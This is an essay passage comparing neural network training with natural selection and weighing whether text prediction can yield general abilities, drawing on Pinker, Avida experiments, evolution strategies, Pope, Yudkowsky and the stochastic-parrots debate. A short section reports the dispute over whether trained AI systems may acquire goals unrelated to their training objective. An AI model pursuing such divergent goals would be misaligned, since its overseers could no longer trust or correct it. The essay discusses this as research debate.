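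Other researchers give different accounts of what drove the process. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats advanced cognition as a result of selection for passing on culture efficiently, rather than as the cause of culture, which is a common view. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* finds that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah demanded, a point similar to Wallace's complaint. It proposes mate choice as the explanation, which Wallace had considered and rejected for the singing voice. Group living is not a sufficient explanation either. In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out that companions create uncertainty, which makes cognition useful, but also remove some uncertainty, which makes cognition less necessary.

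These accounts differ on which pressures mattered most. In all of them, intelligence could spread because it affected who survived and had children, and none requires a pressure towards intelligence for its own sake.

### Old faculties, new uses

An account of hunting and cooperation doesn't by itself explain calculus, which Pinker attributes to the reuse of old faculties for new subjects. English speakers use the same words for a messenger who "went from Paris to Istanbul", an inheritance that "went to Fred" and a traffic light that "went from green to red". Pinker takes this as a sign that people can apply their understanding of movement to ownership and to changes of state. An object that has moved from one place to another is now at the second and no longer at the first, and the same inference holds for property that changes hands. It also extends to a variable that takes different values.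 So a mind that evolved to reason about places and forces, and that can combine such ideas freely, has much of what science requires.

Biologists call this kind of reuse "exaptation", a word Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed in 1982 for traits that are now useful in a role they did not evolve for. Feathers are the standard example, since dinosaurs that could not fly had them, perhaps for warmth or display. In 1979 Gould and Richard Lewontin had described traits that were not selected for any role. They compared these traits to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould later used reading as a human example. The brain reached its present size long before anyone could write, so whatever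 lets people read must have evolved for other reasons or as a by-product.

Pinker's view only partly conflicts with Gould's. Pinker says that it is superfluous to give exaptation a primary role in explaining the human mind, and that reasoning, cooperation and language arose because they were useful. But he also says that people do science and mathematics by co-opting these abilities for subjects those faculties did not evolve to handle. The remaining dispute is over how much of ordinary human thought is adaptation and how much is by-product, which is difficult to settle because our ancestors left bones and tools but no record of their thinking.

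Reuse is also hard work, much of it cultural. Pinker observes that in most times and places people have had exact words only for "one", "two" and "many", and that untrained people's ideas about motion are medieval. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes how people build information-rich surroundings in which children then develop abilities such as reading and mathematics. On this account, the process started from a mind much like a chimpanzee's, and small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention were enough to begin it. A child born 30,000 years ago may have had much the same capacity to learn algebra as a child today, but algebra did not exist yet, and its notation took many generations to develop.

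This greatly weakens Wallace's argument. He was right that selection can't prepare an organ for future needs, but he wrongly assumed that an organ can do only what it evolved to do. It is hard to build a faculty that works for traps, routes and bargains but for nothing else.

### Creatures that execute adaptations

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. An animal with the trait uses it whether or not it still helps, and needs no idea of fitness to do so.

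A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is normally the sea, and turtles that went that way survived to lay eggs. Where there are streetlights behind the beach, hatchlings crawl inland and die. A clever enough turtle that was trying to maximise its fitness would notice that something was wrong, but hatchlings don't, because they follow a rule about light. Similarly, people like sugar because sweetness once marked ripe fruit, and they still like it in soft drinks. They also still want sex when they use contraception, although they know it will not lead to children.

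In the environment where a trait evolved, executing the trait can be almost impossible to distinguish from maximising fitness, which is why the "as if" models work as often as they do. The difference becomes visible when the environment changes. Humans are the extreme case because they can represent reproduction as a goal, and some do want as many children as possible. Most instead want things like food, friends, status, music or the solution to a problem, and they keep wanting these things whether or not they lead to descendants.

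Explaining why an evolved ability exists usually involves reproduction, but explaining how it works in the animal may not. For example, one could fully describe how a hunter finds an armadillo in terms of smoke, tunnels and the sound of a knotted vine, without mentioning reproduction.

### Evolving a logic function from nothing

Fossils can't show each step by which a complex ability evolved. To observe the steps, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, they tested whether selection could produce a function too complicated to arise all at once.

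Each run began with 3,600 identical programs. Each program was a loop of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors occasionally changed, deleted or inserted instructions. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, which kept the population size constant. Programs needed energy to run, and those with more energy copied themselves faster.

A program could speed up its energy supply by reading two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the right answer to a logic problem. Of the nine problems, the two easiest each doubled the supply, and the hardest, called EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program must output a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so for 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001. NAND was the only logic operation among the 26 available instructions, and EQU takes at least five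 NANDs in the right arrangement. The shortest program for EQU that the team could write by hand had 19 instructions. The ancestor couldn't solve any of the problems, and no single mutation would have enabled it to.

The team let populations evolve for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations and varied which functions earned energy.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
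|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU was rewarded, none of the 50 populations evolved it, although they tried more distinct programs on average than populations also rewarded for other functions (21.5 million against 12.2 million). There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so blind search can test only a tiny fraction of them. The result suggests that EQU would evolve this way in at most about 6% of runs of this length, though it doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve this way.

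When simpler functions were also rewarded, each gave the programs that performed it an advantage, so selection kept it and later mutations could build on it. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. EQU needed 35 of them, 22 of which were also used for simpler functions. This is exaptation on a small scale, and here the researchers could check it by disabling the instructions one at a time.

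No single simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The team withheld the reward for each one in turn, then for each pair, and at least one population in ten evolved EQU every time. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful. In the closely studied population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the program that first performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. The same was true of harmful mutations in two other populations.

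Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function with useful stepping stones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such stepping stones, and that the populations without them confirm this. The reply is fair, but the researchers chose which functions to reward, and EQU was one of them, so the Avida experiment doesn't show that an ability can evolve without a reward of its own. It shows that a large reward for a finished ability can be useless when none of the steps toward it are rewarded. Gradient descent faces a similar requirement with skills that help only when complete, although training a network works quite differently from copying and culling programs.

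Programs spread in all of these environments by copying themselves faster than their neighbours, but the abilities that helped them do so differed between environments. Someone who knew only that Avida favours fast copying could not have predicted whether logic would evolve. Even someone who knew every reward could have given only rough odds, since 27 of the 50 populations in the environment with the most rewards never evolved EQU.

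### Why most lineages stayed simple

Bacteria, plants and fungi have no brains, yet they have been reproducing successfully for far longer than people have existed. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call it an outdated view that natural selection drives life towards ever greater intelligence. A brain uses a lot of energy, and Pinker adds that a large one makes birth dangerous and is vulnerable to falls, mutations and parasites. Selection therefore works against brains unless thinking helps reproduction more than these drawbacks hurt it. Similarly, when Avida rewarded only EQU, no program ever earned a reward for logic, so the programs tended to become shorter and to copy themselves faster.

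It is uncertain why the benefits of intelligence outweighed its costs in human ancestors. Pinker suggests that they happened to have several advantages at once. They already walked upright and had hands that could grip, so they could act on a good idea for a tool. They ate some meat, which feeds a large brain and takes cunning to get, and they lived in groups where skills could spread. Across species, greater intelligence is associated with meat-eating, larger groups and longer childhoods. But only one living species has language and advanced tools, and Pinker concedes that one case is too few for a statistical test. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* asks why chimpanzees and bonobos, close relatives of humans, did not evolve the same way, and doubts that a different habitat fully explains it.

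Human intelligence does not prove that selection, given enough time, tends to produce minds like ours, because only creatures with such minds can consider the question. Whether high intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a billion, everyone who asks how likely it was will find that it evolved in their own lineage. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence favours the higher figure, but nobody can treat their own lineage as one picked at random that happened to be intelligent.

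Other animals are better evidence, because human observers would exist whether or not those animals were clever. Pinker mentions that octopuses are highly intelligent. Their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, long before either had a large brain, so considerable intelligence has evolved at least twice. But as far as anyone knows, only humans have developed mathematics.

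## How far does training a network resemble natural selection?

People usually make the comparison with evolution in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it is an argument with five premises:

1. Natural selection favours variants only for how well they leave copies of themselves.
2. It nevertheless produced animals that navigate, plan and reason, although the definition of fitness mentions none of these abilities.
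3. It did so because the abilities helped their owners to survive and have young.
4. Training a network is like natural selection, because both keep the changes that improve a single score.
5. Many abilities would improve a network's score at predicting text.

The conclusion is that training a network to predict text can produce abilities that the objective doesn't specify. The history of life supports the premises about selection, and the invoice and mystery novel examples support the premise about text. The weak point is the claimed similarity between training and selection. Someone tuning a radio to reduce static also keeps the changes that improve a single score, but the radio learns nothing. The argument therefore needs either a closer similarity than this or a version that doesn't depend on similarity.

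### Two loops in the making of a brain

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a response to the debate under Piper's column, the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks people who call a chatbot "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels of optimisation. Two nested loops of optimisation made the human brain. In the outer loop, evolution shaped the genome. But a genome can't contain your mother's face or the vocabulary of your native language, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience in an inner loop.

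Alexander describes the inner loop using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts signals from the senses, compares them with the signals that arrive, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. A brain that gets good at predicting the sight and sound of a tiger will have learned that tigers are orange and pounce. Likewise, a child learns addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", though Alexander admits that this is oversimplified. Someone doing a sum years later thinks about carrying the one and doesn't feel that they are predicting anything.

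| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning builds | A world model and ordinary reasoning | Probably a world model too |

The popular comparison pairs reproduction with next-token prediction, which are in different rows of this table. Alexander concedes that the analogy is "slightly off" for this reason, but defends it as a teaching aid for readers who haven't heard that brains may learn by prediction. The corrected comparison is closer because it matches one learning process with another, but the science behind it is less certain. Biologists have far better evidence for natural selection than neuroscientists have for predictive coding as a general account of learning, and brains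 also learn from rewards and punishments such as food and pain.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope matches the levels in much the same way in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He pairs the genome with the training code, the connections between neurons with the network's weights, and the momentary activity of neurons with the activity inside the network.

Researchers differ on whether to compare pretraining to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) points out that animals are born with many abilities already in place. A colt can walk within hours, and deer mice dig the burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. A network with random weights has no such innate abilities, so its training has to supply both what an animal inherits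 through evolution and what it learns after birth. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name, or as inaccurate, as "supervised learning". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy takes a similar view in a post that MarketNews reproduced, calling pretraining "our crappy evolution". Pretraining resembles evolution in its starting point and learning in how it makes changes, so neither comparison fits completely.

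### What a gene's-eye view leaves out

The gene's-eye view, which the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene*, treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" repeats the mistake of that view. In both cases, people explain how something is put together piece by piece and assume that nothing else needs explaining.

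Selfish genetic elements, which are stretches of DNA that spread by making extra copies of themselves, are one problem for the gene's-eye view. They often spread at the expense of the genome's ability to make and regulate proteins. To explain what happens to them, a biologist has to consider selection on the whole genome as well as competition between its parts. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators spread. In the wolf example, the genes for long legs are replicators, and the wolf that catches the deer is an interactor.

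Grzankowski and colleagues imagine two language models, one that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. The baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so describing them that way can't explain the difference. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute it to the network of associations between tokens that each model has learned.

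The two systems were trained on different text, which explains why one can answer questions about baseball and the other about baking. Someone defending the word "just" could reply that this explains the difference without describing what is inside the systems. But it doesn't explain how either system will respond to a question unlike any in its training text, which depends on what the system learned from that text.

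Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why the reduction should stop at tokens, since one could equally call a model "just a number cruncher". They answer that training adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is part of what the system is for. But developers then adjust the system again to answer questions and give advice. On this account, a chatbot is like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, however many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that. The argument doesn't cover base models, which developers haven't adjusted for these further uses.

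*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A description of GeneGPT that mentioned only its prediction objective would leave out the tools, which caused the improvement.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that simple reinforcement learning and natural selection follow the same mathematical rule. Suppose a model chooses among several replies at random, in proportion to a weight on each, and adds to a reply's weight whenever it succeeds. On average, a reply's share of the total weight then grows in proportion to its current share times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average payoff. The same rule describes how long-legged wolves spread, if "share" means share of the population and "payoff" means fitness. In pretraining,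 however, the model doesn't have to find the right token by trial and error, because the training text supplies it. The parallel fits the later stages of training better than it fits pretraining.

### Blind mutations and calculated slopes

Mutations occur regardless of whether they will help, while gradient descent calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that this difference can disappear on average.

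They consider a single network and add a small random number to every weight. If the loss L falls, they keep the mutation. If it rises by ΔL, they keep the mutation with probability e^(−β·ΔL), where a larger β means a stricter test. Then they repeat. For very small mutations, the average change in the weights x per step is

Δx = −(βσ²/2) · ∇L

where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, although nobody calculated a gradient. Any single run also has random noise, which disappears only in the average over many runs. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those where networks in a population exchange information or where mutations change a network's layout, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Biological evolution is more complicated still.

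The result is about the direction of change, and we can infer little from it about how much computation is needed. In a network with 7 billion weights, a typical random mutation moves only about 1/84,000 of its length along the gradient, because this share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. The rest of the movement is in directions unrelated to the gradient.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used mutation to train a small language model from scratch on next-token prediction, with up to 1,048,576 mutated copies at each step (*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*). It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a comparison model trained with gradients. The two models had different architectures, so we can't conclude from these losses that mutation is the better method. A loss of 3.40 is also high. By Gwern's rough figures,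 a model at that level has learned some spelling and punctuation but doesn't yet write sentences that make sense. Still, the experiment shows that a search can begin to reduce next-token prediction loss without calculating gradients.

The method, called an evolution strategy, is also less like evolution than its name suggests. It creates many mutated copies of a parent network and scores them. It then moves the parent by an average of the mutations, counting each one for or against according to its score, and discards all the copies. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied the method to finetuning models with billions of weights.

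Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, used evolution strategies to tune a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game, with only 30 mutated copies per step. Early in training, some copies did better than the parent. Later, all 30 did worse, but the parent kept improving. Dailey and colleagues explain this by the geometry of spaces with billions of dimensions. Random mutations there all have nearly the same length, so they do similar amounts of general damage, and the differences between their scores still show which directions are better. Averaging 30 mutations keeps the useful part of the step and shrinks the useless part by a factor of about 5.5. Moving a short distance toward the best copy also worked, but less well.

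Natural selection has no such procedure. If every pup in a litter is less fit than its parents, no mechanism averages the pups' mutations, reverses the worst ones and gives the result to the parents.

The search method can also affect which abilities a model keeps. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that tuning models by mutation can make them lose abilities they already had. So the objective alone doesn't determine a model's abilities, because two methods that improve the same score can leave it with different ones.

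For the argument about capabilities, natural selection's blindness is mainly a handicap. Gradient descent calculates which small changes would help, so it should find gradual improvements much faster than natural selection, which relies on random mutations. Evolution may have one advantage, though. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that natural selection can try whole alternative ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a fixed design.

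### A small genome and a large brain

Evolution can't set the connections of a human brain one at a time. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and that specifying where each one goes takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters and holds 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits per letter. The genome of a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections can specify nearly all of its wiring, but a mammal's genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, model it as compressing a network with some loss of detail.

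Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to differ from natural selection in what it learns. Natural selection on our ancestors could add only a few bits of information per generation, so it had to favour simple solutions that worked widely. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it adjusts every weight directly, and it can store an enormous number of separate patterns. Their "wild guess" was that the models of 2024 consisted largely of shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structure. By August 2025 they found newer models less shallow.

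Pope doubts that a network trained by mutation would learn simpler methods than one trained by gradients, which already strongly favour simple methods. Pope thinks a more important difference is that evolution adjusts a learning process, while gradient descent adjusts the network that has learned. This distinction is more useful here because a small genome leads to general abilities only if it builds a brain that learns them. Many animals with small genomes rely on fixed routines instead.

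### What passes from one generation to the next

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) uses this distinction to object to any comparison between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in an AI's capabilities. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew rapidly within a few thousand years, after billions of years of evolution.

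Pope attributes the takeoff to humans passing on what they learned, first by teaching and later also by writing. Nearly everything other animals learn is lost when they die, and only their genes pass to their young. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one small change to the gene pool. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives as culture, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

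The figure is only an illustration, because it treats one update in a brain and one generation of selection as equal amounts of progress. Pope considers this conservative, since an update in a brain probably achieves more. The explanation doesn't depend on the exact number, only on a huge amount of learning going to waste until some of it was preserved.

AI training has no comparable waste to recover, because gradient descent carries each update forward in the weights and developers don't delete a network after every step of some larger search. To reproduce the human case, they would have to give the inner learner billions of times as much compute as the outer process, then discard what it learned each time. Pope cites a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop, and a later experiment that got about the same performance after removing almost all of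 that compute.

Pope and Yudkowsky disagree largely about goals. Yudkowsky argues that selection for reproduction left people with other desires, so training an AI on good behaviour may not make it want good things. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* also quotes him as saying that human technology, including contraception, came "in one very fast burst" compared with the pace of natural selection. Pope replies that modern people have new brains that learned from different experiences, unlike ancient people moved to a new environment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how one trained network will act somewhere new. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, covers the same dispute. One character predicts that an AI's goals will bear no resemblance to its training objective, and the other answers that developers train for specific tasks all the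 time.

Pope's account is informative about capabilities even if those disputes stay unresolved. Pope argues that people gained so many abilities because science and culture gave their brains a wider range of things to learn from, not because of a small change in brain design. If so, one shouldn't expect an AI to become skilled in a new field without data from that field. Science and culture can't be the whole explanation, since a chimpanzee raised among books doesn't learn algebra. Pope allows for this by saying that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in scale.

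Pope's account also implies that selection for reproduction made people able to do calculus only indirectly. It produced brains that learn, and those brains acquired calculus from teachers and books, through whatever process of prediction and reward drives human learning. How much selection had already built into those brains is disputed. An answer posted under CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) agrees with Pope that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, but also describes another school, including Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, that gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

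### Rivals, breeders and changing surroundings

Natural selection needs a population, although Whitelam and colleagues showed that a process can follow a slope without one. The population matters mainly because its members are part of each other's surroundings. A gazelle has to outrun predators that are also getting faster, and a person has to deal with other people who are also planning. In pretraining, by contrast, the text doesn't change as the model improves.

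AI developers do select among whole models, dropping some designs and copying others. Boudry and Friederich consider this a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because engineers introduce changes they expect to work, companies borrow ideas from rivals, and a new model can be a complete redesign. They consider domestication the closest biological parallel. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* makes the same comparison for training itself, since developers choose the text and the rewards much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. However, a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example.

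Developers can select for abilities in a model as breeders select for traits, which makes it harder to say which abilities are by-products of the training objective. For example, developers may add more mathematics to the training text because they want a model that is good at mathematics. Mathematical skill isn't in the formula for the loss, but the developers still selected for it. A fair test of what the objective alone can produce would use abilities that nobody was trying to improve.

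Changing surroundings also affect whether learning is useful. Zador imagines two species, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If both reach the same adult level, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive. Learning is useful when inborn knowledge can't be good enough. For example, a fruit-eating animal can be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

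This pressure exists even when the training text is fixed, because each document has its own characters, topic and style. A model that can pick these up as it reads will predict the rest of the document better than one that relies only on stored facts, so pretraining should favour in-context learning.

Failure also affects animals and models differently. Karpathy writes in *The space of minds* that for an animal "failing at any task means death", while a language model can fail at something like counting the letters in "strawberry" without much consequence. He therefore expects models to be more uneven in their abilities than animals. This exaggerates the danger for animals, which survive many failures, but one mistake with a snake can end an animal's chances of having young, however rarely it meets snakes. By contrast, a skill that is rarely needed barely changes a model's average loss,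 even if it affects the token that a reader cares about most.

### Learning from those who already know

The largest difference is that natural selection had no examples of the abilities it produced. When the first hunters with a little more foresight appeared, there was no record of how a cleverer creature would have caught an armadillo. Whether they ate or went hungry slightly changed which genes became common over many generations. A network, by contrast, can be trained on a written account of the Yanomamö hunt that explains the whole method and the reason for each step.

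Karpathy explains pretraining by comparing it to evolution. Nobody is going to rerun evolution, but training on the internet's many documents can give billions of weights a useful starting point. The people who wrote those documents had already learned to count, argue and plan, and their writing contains traces of these skills.

Text also supplies intermediate steps that evolution needs luck to find, and that Lenski and colleagues had to build into Avida. When a textbook shows the working for a long division, the model is trained to predict every line, and each line adds its own part to the loss. The model can therefore improve on one step before it can do the whole calculation. Many documents give only the answer, but those that show the working make the calculation much easier to learn.

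This makes text prediction more likely than natural selection to produce humanlike abilities quickly. It also makes a success a weaker parallel to evolution, because evolution produced reasoning where none had existed, while a language model learns from the writings of billions of people who could already reason. The similarity to evolution therefore can't show that a network would develop such abilities without human writing.

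Learning from human text also doesn't mean acquiring skills the way humans did. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They accept that such prediction takes some form of intelligence, but it need not be the same form that humans have. A model could therefore do well on the tasks people write about by using an unfamiliar method.

### One case against a rule, or grounds for a forecast

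Natural selection is a counterexample to the general rule that narrow objectives produce only narrow abilities. Without that rule, we can't infer that a language model must have narrow abilities because its training objective is narrow. This holds even though genomes are small and evolution had no textbooks, because the counterexample doesn't depend on training resembling selection.

A critic could reply that reproduction is a broad objective because succeeding at it may take many skills, such as hunting, hiding and courtship. By that standard, next-token prediction may be broad too, since predicting text may take arithmetic, geography and a sense of what people want. If so, the short formula for the loss doesn't show what a model can't do.

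The critic could also give up the general rule that narrow objectives produce narrow abilities, and claim only that gradient descent on text produces them. Evolution is not a counterexample to that claim, but the critic can no longer defend it by pointing to the narrowness of the objective. The critic needs a reason specific to networks, such as a tendency to memorise, and experiments can test whether that tendency limits what networks can do.

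The resemblance has to be much closer to support a forecast. Someone who says that language models will learn to plan because evolution produced planners is assuming that the two processes are alike in whatever made planning evolve, and biologists still disagree about what that was. Even one run of evolution doesn't reliably predict another, since Avida populations under identical rewards ended up with different abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares think that rerunning evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results.

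The differences between evolution and training have opposing effects on which abilities a model is likely to acquire. Calculated gradients and human text make many abilities easier to acquire than they were for our ancestors. Some abilities are less likely because training penalizes rare failures only slightly and because the text never reacts to what the model does. Estimating the net result would require knowing the size of each effect, which has to be learned by studying networks. It would help to know, for instance, how often the training text requires an ability and whether a half-learned version already lowers the loss.

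Pope concludes that people should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress once they understand why human abilities grew so quickly and see that AI training lacks the same cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* describes this as arguing that the example "doesn't make anyone's point". Pope's conclusion is reasonable for forecasts of how fast capabilities will grow, but it goes too far for the argument about narrow objectives, which needs evolution only as a counterexample to the general rule that narrow objectives produce narrow capabilities.

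## Is a network trained to predict text only a text predictor inside?

Many critics grant that language models do well on tests but deny that the models do anything like adding, planning or understanding to get those results. In their view, a model trained to predict text learns only which words tend to follow which, and its readers supply the meaning. This began as an argument about meaning, but researchers have since tested parts of it by examining what happens inside the networks.

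### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

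Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Later A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it repeats something B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally A, chased by an angry bear and holding only a couple of sticks, begs for a way to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what A is talking about.

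Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside language. Understanding an expression means working out that intent. They argue that a system trained only on expressions can't learn how they relate to intents, however much text it is given.

Two conclusions follow, and they need different support. One is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which is hard to dispute if it has only ever seen telegraph signals. The other is that it will eventually give itself away, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This second conclusion predicts capabilities, and it assumes that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only memorise, but such a system might also learn a rule that works for new cases.

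Bender and Koller tested this prediction on GPT-2. Asked about the bear, it suggested punching the animal with a stick and running to the store. In five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this addition problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared the same year and was also trained only to predict text, got nearly every two-digit addition right when the prompt included a few examples.

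The failed prediction does not affect the definition, and Bender and Koller also limited their argument in ways that people often forget in later debates. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from datasets that label how one sentence relates to another. They also accept that a suitably equipped learner could learn what computer programs do from a collection of them, if the collection includes tests that list inputs and correct outputs. Most current chatbots have been trained in these kinds of ways, so the argument applies to them less directly than to GPT-2.

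### The parrot

The sceptical view that language models are "stochastic parrots" takes its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the harms of large language models, such as the spread of prejudices from their training text. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". It argues that readers find the result coherent because they imagine a speaker who wants to tell them something, as people always do with language.

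In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender says the phrase "stochastic parrots" was meant to show vividly that the models handle only the form of language. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the models don't have to repeat their training text word for word. Bender would now stress the verb "to parrot", since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. Bender recalls feeling unsure in late 2020, when most language models ranked candidate sentences inside speech-recognition or translation systems and few people used them to write.

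The interview also contains the stronger claim that a model only ever works with which next word is likely, and that any truth in the result is there by chance. This is hard to reconcile with models' performance on arithmetic. Guessing at random among the numbers from 20 to 198 would give the correct sum of two two-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. A model that is nearly always right must have some procedure for arriving at the correct answer, even if nothing in the model is aimed at truth.

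Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the 2021 definition sentence by sentence and is largely sympathetic. One of the definition's claims is that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Salvaggio would allow that a language model has a model of its own closed world, which is built from how people talk and differs from the state of the world we live in. Salvaggio is less convinced by the claim that the text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, because companies tune their models on people's ratings, which fits the text to an imagined reader.

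Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's four authors, argued in a 2026 essay, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, that the phrase applies only to language models, not to the larger systems that companies build around them. People now use the phrase to make claims about intent, accountability, grounding and mechanism, and evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Examining a network's internals can test only the claims about mechanism, such as the claim that it lacks a world model.

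Some early evidence supported the sceptics about how these models work. Bender and Koller describe a test on which BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, seemed to follow arguments remarkably well. When researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that certain words no longer gave away the answer, BERT did no better than chance.

### Does later training change the answer?

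Tyler Austin Harper brought the sceptical view to a wider audience in a June 2025 essay in The Atlantic. Harper calls language models "impressive probability gadgets", in a passage quoted by the blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain*, and says they write without thinking, by guessing which word is likely to follow another.

In her column in The Argument replying to Harper, Kelsey Piper points out that developers also train chatbots to give answers people approve of. She also asked a chatbot for grammatical English that was as surprising as possible in context, and it produced some. Piper argues that a model that can deliberately produce unlikely text can use prediction to choose either likely or unlikely words, and so is more than a predictor. A critic can answer that surprising words are the likely continuation of a request for surprising words. The reader who objected that tuning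 only shifts the predictions added that almost all of the information in a chatbot is already in its base model.

This exchange can't settle how a chatbot arrives at its answers. Tuning would shift a chess-playing model's predictions whether it had learned to search ahead or had memorised famous games. Training a model on people's approval doesn't show that it reasons either, since it could have learned which phrases people like.

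The phrase "statistically informed guesses" is also vague about how a model makes the guesses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, and a prompt may contain thousands of tokens. Nearly every long prompt is new, so a model can't look up what usually followed it and has to compute a probability from what it learned about other texts.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system can't have some mental capacity because it can be described in simple terms, such as statistical calculation or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. The inference needs a further premise, that a system fitting the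 simple description can't have that capacity.

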